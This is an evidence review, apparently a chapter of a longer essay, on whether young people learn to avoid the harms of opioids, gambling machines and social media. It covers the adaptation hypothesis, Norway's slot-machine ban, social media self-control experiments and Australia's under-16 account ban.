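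Surveys could help to separate the two explanations. If teenagers say opioids are as easy to get as before but more dangerous, and fewer try them, learning becomes the better explanation, as it was for cocaine in the late 1980s. The case would be stronger if they had also become wary of any pill that didn't come from a pharmacy. Comparing death rates by race also helps. Between 2019 and 2024, the opioid death rate rose from 17.3 to 22.8 per 100,000 among Black Americans but fell slightly among white Americans. It seems unlikely that white Americans learned about fentanyl and Black Americans didn't, so differences in supply, treatment or the age of users must account for much of that gap.

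The western United States is now a harsher test, because fentanyl powder has been replacing counterfeit pills there and is generally stronger. Tanz and colleagues report that fentanyl concentrations in the urine of western patients in addiction treatment fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years, to about 50% above their starting level. Overdose deaths began rising in several western states in late 2024. Whatever users there had learned, it wasn't enough to protect them from stronger fentanyl. If deaths stay low among westerners under 25 while rising among older users, that would be the best evidence so far that the young have learned to stay away. If deaths rise in both groups, the earlier fall among the young probably had more to do with what dealers were selling.

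## Do populations get used to gambling machines?

Changes in the drug supply make it hard to tell what opioid users have learned. Gambling machines are easier to study in one respect, because they are legal and governments know roughly how many there are and how much people lose on them. Gambling researchers have also proposed a testable claim, the adaptation hypothesis, that problem gambling levels off or falls as a population gets used to a form of gambling.

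Most of the evidence concerns electronic gaming machines, which include slot machines, poker machines and similar devices for rapid, repeated betting.

### How the machines keep people playing

Until the mid-1980s, American casinos kept slot machines in hallways and near lifts, mainly to occupy the companions of people at the card tables. By 2003, machines earned more than 85% of the industry's profits, according to an estimate by the head of its lobby group. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied this change in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007 for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). She interviewed gamblers, most of whom she met through Gamblers Anonymous and a clinic, and went to trade shows where designers talked about how to get people to play for longer.

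The machines are much faster than older forms of gambling. Players can finish a game every three or four seconds, without waiting for a dealer to shuffle or a horse to run, so they can make about 1,000 bets an hour. If each bet is a dollar and the machine keeps 8% of the money staked, the player loses about $80 an hour on average.

Play also has no natural breaks. Schüll's interviewees described a trance, the "machine zone", in which they forgot time, money and their worries. One, a hotel worker called Mollie, spent whole paychecks in two-day sessions and cashed in her life insurance. She said she wasn't playing to win, and that she put any winnings back into the machine. She wanted to keep playing, and designers called the time players spent doing so "time-on-device".

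Near misses give losing players another reason to continue. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols with the third just above the line. On modern machines a computer chip picks the result, so designers can decide how often near misses occur. Suppose a reel has 22 visible positions, one of them the jackpot symbol, but the chip draws from 64 numbers. If the designer gives one number to the jackpot and five to each of the blanks directly above and below it, the reel will stop next to the jackpot ten times as often as on it. A player who judges the odds by watching will greatly overestimate the chance of winning. In a Canadian experiment, Denis Côté and colleagues (2003) found that people who saw near misses played 33% more games than people who didn't, although later experiments have not always found such an effect.

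Players can understand all of this without becoming any safer. Mollie told Schüll that gambling had made her wiser about her chances, "but also weaker, less able to stop." Hans Olav Fekjaer also describes a strong contrast between the attitudes and actions of problem gamblers in Norway. Mollie's experience could in principle have protected the next generation. She warned her eleven-year-old son, who played video games constantly, that he might end up with a problem, but she said he didn't listen.

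Other people's losses are also easy to miss. Schüll cites research in which regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. Harm that comes this quickly should be easy to learn from, as it was with crack, but a gambler can keep it secret. One businessman she met moved money between accounts and tried to intercept the post to hide his losses from his wife, so his neighbours were unlikely to learn from them.

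Schüll found her interviewees mostly at support groups, so her interviews don't show how many people tried the machines, got bored and left. Those people may have developed the "callouses" that Doctorow describes among FarmVille players. The interviews show how a machine can keep addicts playing even when they understand how it works, but finding out how common that is requires surveys of whole populations.

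### Manufacturers learn too

Manufacturers and casinos study how people gamble while players get used to the machines. Nearly 82% of local gamblers in Las Vegas belonged to loyalty clubs, whose cards record how much each member plays. Schüll describes in *The Touch-point Collective* how casinos moved from telephone surveys and focus groups to software that analyses this behaviour. One gambling executive told the industry that it had "hundreds of touch points a week or month", far more data than other businesses had. Gizmodo reported that at some casinos the software produced nearly 20,000 behavioural models a second at busy times.

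Designers also base new products on players' habits. Nigel Turner gives a 2009 example in which the manufacturer IGT planned "multi-play" slots, which put several games in front of one person, because some gamblers liked to play two or three machines at once.

This gives companies an advantage that grows with each generation. When a 21-year-old plays a slot machine for the first time, the company that made it already has decades of records about people like her. According to Doctorow, resistance can leave a company too poor to find players' next weakness. But a casino that already records every bet can look for it quite cheaply.

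Gambling companies can also use the same records to protect players. Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, telephones customers who lose a lot and encourages them to think about their gambling. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomized trial in which expected losses over the following year fell by 30% among customers who got a call, 13% among those who got a letter and 7% among those who got neither. Few private casinos would choose to make such calls to their most profitable customers. By some estimates that Schüll cites, problem gamblers provide 30% to 60% of gambling revenue.

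### Access, total consumption and adaptation

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for how much problem gambling a population has. The simplest, the access hypothesis, is that the number of problem gamblers rises and falls in proportion to the number of machines.

The total consumption hypothesis holds that problem gambling rises with how much people gamble, rather than with how many machines there are. Ingeborg Rossow (2018) explains that it comes from research on alcohol, where populations that drink more on average also have more heavy drinkers. For gambling, the usual measure of consumption is the amount people lose. If a manufacturer replaces 1,000 slow machines with 1,000 fast ones and losses double, the access hypothesis predicts no change in problem gambling and the total consumption hypothesis predicts an increase.

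According to the adaptation hypothesis, problem gambling rises when a new form of gambling arrives, then levels off or falls even if the machines stay. *Physical accessibility of gaming opportunity and its relationship to gaming involvement* (Vasiliadis, Jackson and colleagues, 2013) describes how Debi LaPlante and Howard Shaffer compare gambling to a toxin. They argue that people exposed to it for long enough develop "social immunity", an idea similar to Graham's antibodies.

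The best example offered of a population adapting to gambling machines is Nevada. It had more problem gambling than other states, but the problem did not keep growing in proportion to its years of exposure. Rachel Volberg found in 2002 that people who had recently moved to Nevada had more current gambling problems than long-time residents. Adaptation would produce this difference, but so would migration, because people who like gambling have a reason to move to Nevada and people ruined by it have a reason to leave.

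Long experience of casinos also does not seem to have made Las Vegas residents immune to machines, which are a faster form of gambling. The share of residents who named machines as their favourite form of gambling rose from 30% in 1984 to 78% in 1994. By the mid-1990s, the great majority of people at local Gamblers Anonymous meetings played only machines, whereas earlier members had typically bet on cards or sports. LaPlante and Shaffer correctly predicted that casino employees would have more gambling problems than other people because they are exposed to gambling every day. This fits their theory if harm comes before immunity, but they then need to specify how long immunity takes to develop.

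Max Abbott, a New Zealand psychologist, developed a broader version of the hypothesis. He noticed that estimates of problem gambling in New Zealand had fallen over nine years while gambling losses rose considerably. In his account, adaptation includes greater public awareness and informal social controls, but also treatment, self-help groups and new regulations, such as limits on the number of machines and smoking bans in gambling venues.

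This is a sensible way to describe how a society responds to gambling, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful to anyone who wants to leave gambling alone. If a cap on machines reduced harm, that would confirm Abbott's hypothesis without supporting the adaptation assumption.

### What the Australian and New Zealand surveys found

Australia and New Zealand are good places to compare the hypotheses, because both have many machines and have surveyed problem gambling often. Storer, Abbott and Stubbs (2009), in *Access or adaptation?*, gathered 34 surveys conducted since 1991. They excluded two whose results were several times higher than the rest, then examined how problem gambling varied with the number of machines per adult and the year of the survey.

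The results supported both the access and adaptation hypotheses. Each additional machine was associated with about 0.8 more problem gamblers (likely range 0.6 to 1.0). But where the number of machines per adult stayed the same, the share of adults who were problem gamblers fell by about 0.09 percentage points a year (range 0.04 to 0.14).

In a hypothetical region with a million adults, that yearly fall would mean 900 fewer problem gamblers. Installing about 1,125 new machines a year would cancel it. If the region installed machines faster than that, problem gambling would rise despite continuing adaptation. If it installed none, problem gambling would fall by almost one percentage point in a decade, which is a large change when only one or two adults in a hundred have the problem.

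Supporters of adaptation can reasonably point out that the second case is closer to what happened in Australia. The country had 183,506 machines in 1999 and 200,850 in 2006, an increase roughly in line with population growth. On these estimates, problem gambling should have fallen by about 0.6 points over those seven years.

The same estimates also imply that a place without machines would have had a negative number of problem gamblers after 2007. Storer and his co-authors point this out themselves and warn against extending the trend beyond their data. Nor did they find the plateau that Abbott had predicted, in which further machines would eventually stop adding problem gamblers. When they fitted a curve that could level off, it did so only at one machine for every ten people, far more than any state had, and even that result could easily have been chance. (It is to Abbott's credit that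 he co-wrote the paper.)

A fall over time could mean that people had learned, and some evidence fits this. An earlier study by Abbott and others followed regular gamblers for seven years and found that most either gambled much less often or switched to other forms, mainly lotteries. But *Access or adaptation?* also suggests that problem gamblers may stop because they run out of money, face criminal charges or kill themselves, which is the depletion of the susceptibles again. The surveys also group adults of all ages together, so they can't show whether people born later were safer.

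### Why the surveys are hard to compare

A 2017 analysis of 41 Australian surveys, covering 267,367 adults from 1994 to 2015, compared problem gambling with gambling losses instead of the number of machines. Problem gambling was about 1.33 times as common for each additional percentage point of household income that people in a state lost on machines and in casinos. This supports the total consumption hypothesis, but the likely range is 1.04 to 1.71, so the true relationship could be very weak.

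The researchers fitted three versions of their model because the surveys used different methods and nobody knew exactly how much each method affected the results.

| Adjustments for survey method | How many times as common for each extra 1% of income lost | Clear fall over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mainly from the 41 surveys | 1.35 (1.04–1.74) | No |
| Estimated with guidance from earlier research | 1.33 (1.04–1.71) | No |
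| Fixed in advance from earlier research | 1.29 (0.98–1.72) | Yes |

Only the version with fixed adjustments supported adaptation by showing a clear fall in problem gambling over time. In that version, problem gambling was about 4% more common for each year further back, or nearly 50% more common ten years earlier. But it is also the only version in which losses might make no difference, because its range for their effect includes 1, meaning no effect. Anyone who uses this version to support adaptation must therefore accept weaker evidence that losses matter.

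The trend depends so much on the adjustments because survey methods changed over the same years. Older surveys mostly used a questionnaire called the South Oaks Gambling Screen. Many later ones used the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which puts fewer people in its worst category. When a state switches from the first to the second, problem gambling seems to fall even if nobody has changed their behaviour. Some surveys also asked these questions only of people who gambled every week, so they missed anyone who gambled rarely but still had serious problems.

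After the researchers adjusted for these differences, sampling error could account for no more than 14% of the remaining variation between surveys, and they couldn't identify the source of the rest. For people at moderate risk, no version of the analysis explained even 1% of the variation. The researchers concluded that comparing such surveys between states or over time may not be valid, and called for national surveys that use the same method for years.

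This criticism also applies to the earlier result in favour of adaptation. Storer, Abbott and Stubbs collected 34 surveys, six of which had used the newer questionnaire. They converted its scores using a single Tasmanian survey that had used both questionnaires. A modest error in the conversion could create an apparent fall in problem gambling over time or hide a real one. The individual surveys are also imprecise. If a survey of 2,000 people finds that 1.5% have a gambling problem, the true rate in the population could be from about 1% to 2%.

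Looking beyond Australia adds only limited evidence. *The Relationship Between Physical Availability of Gambling and Gambling Behaviour* (Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies and gave better ones more weight. For problem gambling, 66% of the weighted evidence supported the access hypothesis. All of the evidence on adaptation supported it, but this came from only four studies, because few researchers had collected data for long enough to see a rise followed by a fall. Abbott wrote or co-wrote two of the four, including the analysis with Storer and Stubbs.

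Another of the four followed residents of Hull, in Quebec, after a casino opened there in 1996. Problem gambling had not increased two or four years later. By the fourth year, though, only 203 of the 810 participants remained, and people with serious gambling problems may have been especially likely to drop out. Hull residents were also more likely than people in a comparison city to say they knew someone who might be a problem gambler.

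### What happened when Norway removed its machines

Norway provides a better test of whether supply or learning explains changes in gambling problems, because its supply of machines changed abruptly. Rossow (2014) reports that in the 1990s the country let more companies operate slot machines and put no limit on winnings, while new machines began to accept banknotes. By 2001 it had about 19,000 machines, many of them in shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. Fekjaer wrote that gambling problems were increasing rapidly as a result. The government banned banknotes in the machines from July 2006 and removed the machines altogether a year later.

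*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) analysed surveys of about 28,000 Norwegians. From 2005 to 2007, 18.7% had played the machines in the past year, compared with 1.5% from 2008 to 2013. Norwegians can't have learned that much about slot machines in so short a time, so nearly all of this drop must have come from the change in supply.

The machines that the state company introduced from 2009 didn't reverse the fall. There were only about a fifth as many, and players had to use a personal card that capped their losses. Participation was still only 1.6% between 2014 and 2018.

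Most former players don't seem to have switched to other kinds of gambling. The share of Norwegians who had gambled at all fell from 82.1% to 76.3%, while the share using foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%. But these figures come from surveys, which heavy gamblers may avoid, and only about 10% of the people the survey company tried to reach in June 2010 took part.

Researchers disagree about whether problem gambling fell too. A study that surveyed 1,293 former slot machine players before and after the ban found that it did, as did surveys of teenagers. But *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, compared surveys from before and after the ban and found no significant change. Another study found that about half of frequent players cut down or stopped.

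Some problem gamblers moved to other games, and others were replaced by new problem gamblers. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) examined 99 patients at a clinic in Bergen. The researchers told the news site Science Norway that the clinic had few patients shortly after the ban but soon had as many as before, including a different type of gambler. Data from one clinic can't show what happened nationally. Rossow reviewed the wider research and concluded that the restrictions had reduced both spending and problem gambling. That seems most likely, although problem gambling probably fell much less than slot machine play.

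Abbott could fairly call the ban a form of adaptation, since Norwegians saw the damage and their government responded. He could also argue that problem gambling would have fallen without a ban if Norway had waited another ten or twenty years. Nobody can rule that out, but the people who would have become problem gamblers in the meantime had good reason to prefer the ban.

More recent figures also favour regulation. A University of Bergen survey found that about 23,000 Norwegians were addicted to gambling, half as many as in 2019, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*. The number at risk fell from 122,000 to 93,000. Ståle Pallesen, one of the researchers, suggested that the causes might include less advertising, stricter rules on payments and a national register of personal debts. However, the pandemic came between the two surveys, and any doubts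 about the Australian comparisons apply to this one too.

### Are younger gamblers safer?

Testing for generational learning requires comparing people of the same age who were born in different years. Data on Norwegian teenagers come close to this comparison. The share who had gambled fell from 78.5% in 2002 to 64.3% in 2010, and the researchers attributed most of the drop to the removal of the machines. *Gambling among 16-year-olds and associated covariates* found that in 2015 young Norwegians were the least likely in the Nordic countries to play slots. It also reported less problem gambling among Finnish teenagers, apparently because Finland had raised its minimum gambling age to 18. These teenagers were safer than earlier ones mainly because adults had restricted their access to the machines.

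Young Finns might have learned to gamble more cautiously. *Trends in Lower-Risk Gambling by Age and Net Income* measured the share of Finns who gambled but stayed below limits that researchers consider lower-risk. From 2011 to 2019, this share rose from 15.9% to 34.6% among men aged 18 to 29, and from 31.5% to 48.5% among women of that age. The rise is good news if heavy gamblers cut down, but less so if it came from people who otherwise wouldn't have gambled. The share also rose in almost every other age group, so at least part of the cause probably wasn't specific to the young.

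Meanwhile, slot machine games have moved to phones. *Changes Over Time and Predictors of Online Gambling* reports that online gambling among Norwegian gamblers increased between 2013 and 2019 because more of them were using mobile phones, and that people who gamble on phones report more problems than those who use computers. A psychologist at an Oslo clinic said in 2023 that the clinic was seeing more people in their twenties than before. Someone whose parents taught her to avoid the machines at the bus station may not recognize the same game on her phone, where she can play unseen for as long as she likes.

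Recent figures on online gambling are worrying. A 2024 meta-analysis by Tran and colleagues, cited in *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025), estimated that 1.4% of the world's adults were problem gamblers. Among people who played online casino games or slots, it estimated the share at 15.8% for adults and 26.4% for adolescents, and among sports bettors at 8.9% and 16.3%. In the United States, where online sports betting spread quickly after a 2018 Supreme Court decision, a 2024 Fairleigh Dickinson University poll found signs of a gambling problem in 10% of men aged 30 or under, compared with 3% of the whole population.

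These comparisons don't prove that today's young people are more vulnerable than their parents were. Young men have long taken more risks with money, and many may gamble less as they get older. Adolescents who gamble online despite age limits are also an unusual group. In Britain, the Gambling Commission found that the share of 11- to 17-year-olds with a gambling problem rose from 0.7% in 2023 to 1.5% in 2024 and was 1.2% in 2025. But these percentages represent only a few dozen children in each survey.

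Since May 2025, the British government has limited adults under 25 to £2 a spin on online slots, while older players may bet £5. The government evidently doubts that young adults are the safest users of these games. If generational learning were protecting people from gambling machines, they should be, because they grew up after decades of publicity about gambling addiction.

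## Are young people learning to resist the harms of social media?

The harm social media does to young people is harder to judge than the harm from tobacco, opioids or gambling machines, and probably harder for teenagers to learn about. Nobody can add it up the way a gambler can add up her losses, and psychologists still disagree about how large it is.

### The dispute over the harm

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015, smartphones replaced a childhood of play with one spent largely online, and that teenagers lost sleep, attention and time with friends as a result. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. There were similar increases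 in several other countries, and Haidt thinks no rival explanation fits the timing as well.

Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that the evidence doesn't show that social media caused the rise. Most studies find only small correlations, which could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time on the platforms. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had already analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

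That figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. But it covers television and games as well as social media, and boys as well as girls. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge put the correlation for girls and social media closer to 0.2, or about 4% of the variation. That correlation is still modest, and it doesn't show which causes which. The critics don't claim that the platforms are harmless, either. In a 2022 study of British data, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

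Experiments in which people stop using a platform are better evidence of cause. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarizes two large ones. In the first, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the second, staying off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 52nd. The second experiment, published in 2025, included about 35,000 people, and its Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

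Other recent results look much larger. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, young adults who gave up social media for a week reported about 25% less depression. But they had chosen to take the break, and the study had no randomized control group, so some of them would probably have improved anyway or felt better because they expected to.

Even the good experiments usually ask people to quit social media while their friends stay on it. If Haidt is right, much of the harm comes from changes to a whole school's social life, which one student can't reverse by deleting an app. Experiments on individuals would then underestimate the harm. This is plausible, but it also makes Haidt's hypothesis harder to refute with the best evidence available. A trial in Bradford, England, which Orben co-leads, is meant to address this problem by limiting social media use across whole school year groups.

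A teenager also can't easily find out for herself whether social media harms her, although in Rogers's model of cultural evolution anyone who investigates gets the right answer. If she quits Instagram for a week, she loses her friends' company at once, while any benefit may be too small to notice, so she could easily conclude that the platform was good for her. She may be right, as UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* mentions research in which LGBTQ young people found refuge and community online. Watching others won't help much either, because almost everyone she knows uses social media and a depressed classmate may be depressed for other reasons.

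Tobacco companies had to manufacture doubt about the harms of smoking, while much of the doubt about social media comes from honest disagreement among independent researchers. Teenagers who want to keep scrolling can still use that doubt as an excuse, as smokers did.

### What teenagers say and what they do

American teenagers have become more wary of social media. The Pew Research Center reported in *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025) that 48% of those aged 13 to 17 thought it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32% in 2022. The share who thought they spent too much time on it rose from 36% to 45%, and 44% said they had cut back.

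Only 14%, however, thought social media had a mostly negative effect on them personally. Some of the others may be right, since the harm could fall mainly on a minority. But they can't all be less vulnerable than their friends, and someone who thinks only other people are at risk has little reason to change.

Time spent on social media may have peaked. In the *Financial Times*, John Burn-Murdoch (2025) analysed surveys of 250,000 people in more than 50 countries by the research company GWI. He found that people aged 16 and over in the developed world spent about 2 hours 20 minutes a day on social media at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022. The decline was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties. In North America, however, use was still rising.

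The best evidence of changing beliefs comes from the United States, where use hadn't fallen. In late 2025, roughly one in five American teenagers told Pew that they were on TikTok almost constantly, and about as many said the same of YouTube. Those who cut back may have been offset by others who used more, or they may have returned after a few weeks.

People also report their own use inaccurately. A 2021 review led by Douglas Parry compared what people said with what their devices had recorded and found a correlation of only about 0.4. A teenager who becomes ashamed of scrolling may report less of it without doing less of it. The GWI figures are also self-reported, so part of the apparent peak could be a change in what people are willing to admit.

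Depression among American adolescents has fallen as well, from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024 in the same national survey that recorded the rise. On Haidt's account, this could be the first sign that social media is passing the decline test. But the pandemic was ending over those years, and American teenagers don't seem to have spent much less time online. If Odgers is right that social media had little to do with the rise, it may have had little to do with the fall too.

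It's also early to expect generational learning. Facebook opened in 2004, so most parents of today's teenagers first used social media as adults. A child born in 2026 is more likely to have parents who were on Instagram at 14 and can describe what it was like.

### Knowing and scrolling anyway

Teenagers who are warier of social media might not use it less, and one reason is limited self-control. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how far people's use departs from what they would choose in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app for the study that recorded their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

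The researchers define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using a product today makes people want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use it more than they had planned. To measure habit formation, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

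To measure self-control problems, the team let some participants set daily limits for each app, most of which they couldn't immediately override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply decide to stop.

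The economists then used a model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than 22 minutes because using an app less also weakens the habit. As a rough illustration, if each minute of reduction leads to slightly more than half a minute of further reduction, the total is 22 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, which approaches 48.

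Participants also understood that the apps were habit-forming, since they predicted fairly accurately that the payments would lower their use even after the money stopped. But those who knew three weeks ahead that payments were coming hardly cut down in advance, although this would have made the later reduction easier. Their response was about 12% of what the model predicts for someone who acts on that understanding. Telling participants that social media is habit-forming would therefore have achieved little.

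Allcott and colleagues discuss the study's limitations in their later summary. It took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now, and the researchers guided people through setting their limits. The participants were 34 years old on average, though the main effects were similar for those under 30. Teenagers may well find it harder to stop. The psychologist Amanda Guyer told UC Davis that the brain structures that restrain impulses don't fully develop until the early twenties, while sensitivity to reward peaks in adolescence.

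The experiment also suggests that social media differs from cigarettes. *Digital Addiction* estimates that people would choose about two-thirds of their use even with perfect self-control, and that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, whereas most British smokers regret ever starting.

### The collective trap

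A teenager with good self-control might still stay on a platform she dislikes, because leaving would cut her off from everyone else. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this effect among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how much each would pay, or need to be paid, for students at the university to deactivate together. To encourage honest answers, they told students that some choices could have real consequences.

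| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The second row suggests that much of the $59 in the first row reflects the cost of missing out rather than how highly users value TikTok. After counting that cost, the researchers estimated that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. Students without accounts would also have paid for others to leave.

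These amounts are averages for students of a particular age, and four weeks without TikTok is a smaller change than a world without it. Some students may have wanted the others to leave because they disapproved of scrolling, rather than because they felt trapped. The amounts are therefore rough, but the change from wanting payment to offering it is hard to explain if people use the platforms only because they enjoy them.

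The trap is a more serious obstacle to generational learning than ignorance. A smoker who learns about lung cancer can protect her own lungs by quitting, but a student who learns that Instagram makes her year group unhappy can't protect the group by quitting, and she bears all the social consequences if she tries. Even if every student learned this at the same time, they could all stay on Instagram, each waiting for the others to leave.

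### From feeds to chats and AI

Young people could also leave the old platforms for something that meets the same want. J.D. Capelouto (2026) argues in the Semafor article *Tech faces its Big Tobacco moment, but teens have already moved on* that teenagers and technology companies have turned their attention to AI while the courts are still dealing with Instagram, and compares this to kids who "have already switched to vapes."

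In Pew's late-2025 survey, about two-thirds of American teenagers used AI chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. But the same teenagers still used TikTok and YouTube, so AI seems to have added to their social media use more than replaced it. Whether AI companions are safer or more harmful than social media feeds is a separate question.

Individual platforms have also changed. Someone who joined Instagram in 2013 to see friends' photographs now finds a stream of short videos by strangers, picked by software to hold her attention. In a survey she would still count as an Instagram user, but what she learned about envying her friends' holidays may not help her with the videos. Meanwhile, conversations between friends have moved into private chats, where a parent or older sibling is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

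Caution about social media may carry over to AI better than caution about cigarettes did to vapes. Capelouto cites a Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Young people's use of AI increased anyway, just as many American teenagers still use TikTok despite their growing distrust of social media.

### Australia's age limit

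If young people can't leave social media individually, a government could try to move them all off it at once. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$54.6 million, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*. Children and parents face no penalty, and messaging services and most games are exempt.

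Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. This figure doesn't show how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and open another after losing one. eSafety, the online safety regulator, questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the rule and again about three months later. The table gives the main results from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026).

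| | Late 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

About three in five children used social media at least daily in both surveys. Use of Pinterest, which the rule didn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, while children used AI chatbots no more often than before. The increase in messaging isn't clearly a substitute for social media, because girls messaged more without using social media any less often. Some children had started secondary school between the surveys, which could have given them more people to message.

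Most children who kept accounts needed little skill to do so. Half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Those who did meet an obstacle engaged in social learning, though not the kind legislators had hoped for. Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, held focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16, who had discovered how the age checks worked, where they failed and how to get around them.

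*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth et al., 2026) found that 63.8% of Australians aged 14 and 15 had used a platform banned for under-16s in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If both groups would have used these platforms at the same rate without the ban, about 27% of the would-be users aged 14 and 15 were complying (1 − 63.8/87.1). The true figure could be lower, because 14-year-olds may use social media less than 18-year-olds even without a ban.

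The study also asked teenagers how many of their peers would have to stop before they stopped too. Those under the ban answered 68% on average, but believed that about 30% had stopped. Compliance could therefore unravel. Suppose 27 students in a year of 100 have stopped, but seven of them aren't willing to stay off when so few others have. When they return, only 20 are left, and some of those now feel too isolated to continue. The first version of the study estimated that compliance would settle at around 15%. A later version with about 2,000 respondents, also titled *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), put the figure in the low single digits.

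That forecast relies on teenagers' guesses about what they would do, and the two versions' different answers show how sensitive it is. It had also not clearly come true by July 2026, when researchers from James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024. This is a poor result for the ban, but the sample is too small to show whether compliance was rising or falling.

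Popularity may be a bigger problem. Australian teenagers regard those who obey the ban as less popular than those who don't. Bursztyn and colleagues contrast this with American smoking, where connected groups of friends quit together and those who carried on drifted to the edge of their social networks. Educated, higher-status people gave up cigarettes first, so a teenager who wanted to look successful had a reason not to smoke. In Australia, the same teenager has a reason to stay on Snapchat. (The later version adds that users of banned platforms have twice as many Instagram followers as non-users, but this is weak evidence of status, since people gain followers by using Instagram.)

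Instead of bans, *Why Bans Fail* recommends norm campaigns, limits that apply to whole school grades, and caps on daily time. The limits in *Digital Addiction* give some support to caps, at least for adults. However, Bursztyn founded a company that sells digital wellness tools, Duckworth advises it, and both hold shares in it.

Defenders of the ban can fairly say that it has hardly begun. eSafety blames the platforms' weak age checks, and its commissioner explained in the *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that the regulator must prove systemic non-compliance in court rather than simply issue fines. The share of children who think that those without social media are missing out fell from 43% to 36%, which is a modest but real sign that norms can change. They might change more if platforms enforced the ban.

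Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33%. This early side effect of the law would make learning at home harder, because parents who think the law keeps their 12-year-old off Snapchat are unlikely to talk to the child about it.

### American juries

The United States has no comparable national age limit, and the main pressure has come from lawsuits. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after another against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, which the judge later refused to overturn (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July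 (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Another trial of Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August.

The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims are pending. If Meta loses its appeal and many of the other claims succeed, removing features such as endless scrolling may become cheaper than defending them. Teenagers would then be safer without having learned to resist the harms, just as patients were when their doctors prescribed less morphine.

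The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether two companies had harmed one person, so their verdict doesn't settle the scientific dispute. They could be right about her even if Orben and Przybylski are right that the average effect is small, just as a drug can injure one patient and help most others. Parents are still likely to hear the verdict as a judgement on social media in general, and it may change their beliefs more than another decade of correlational studies would.

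### Has private learning failed?

The Australian government describes its social media ban as a form of social learning. A spokesperson called it "a cultural change" in The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government compared it to minimum drinking ages. More than a dozen other countries have adopted, drafted or proposed similar laws.

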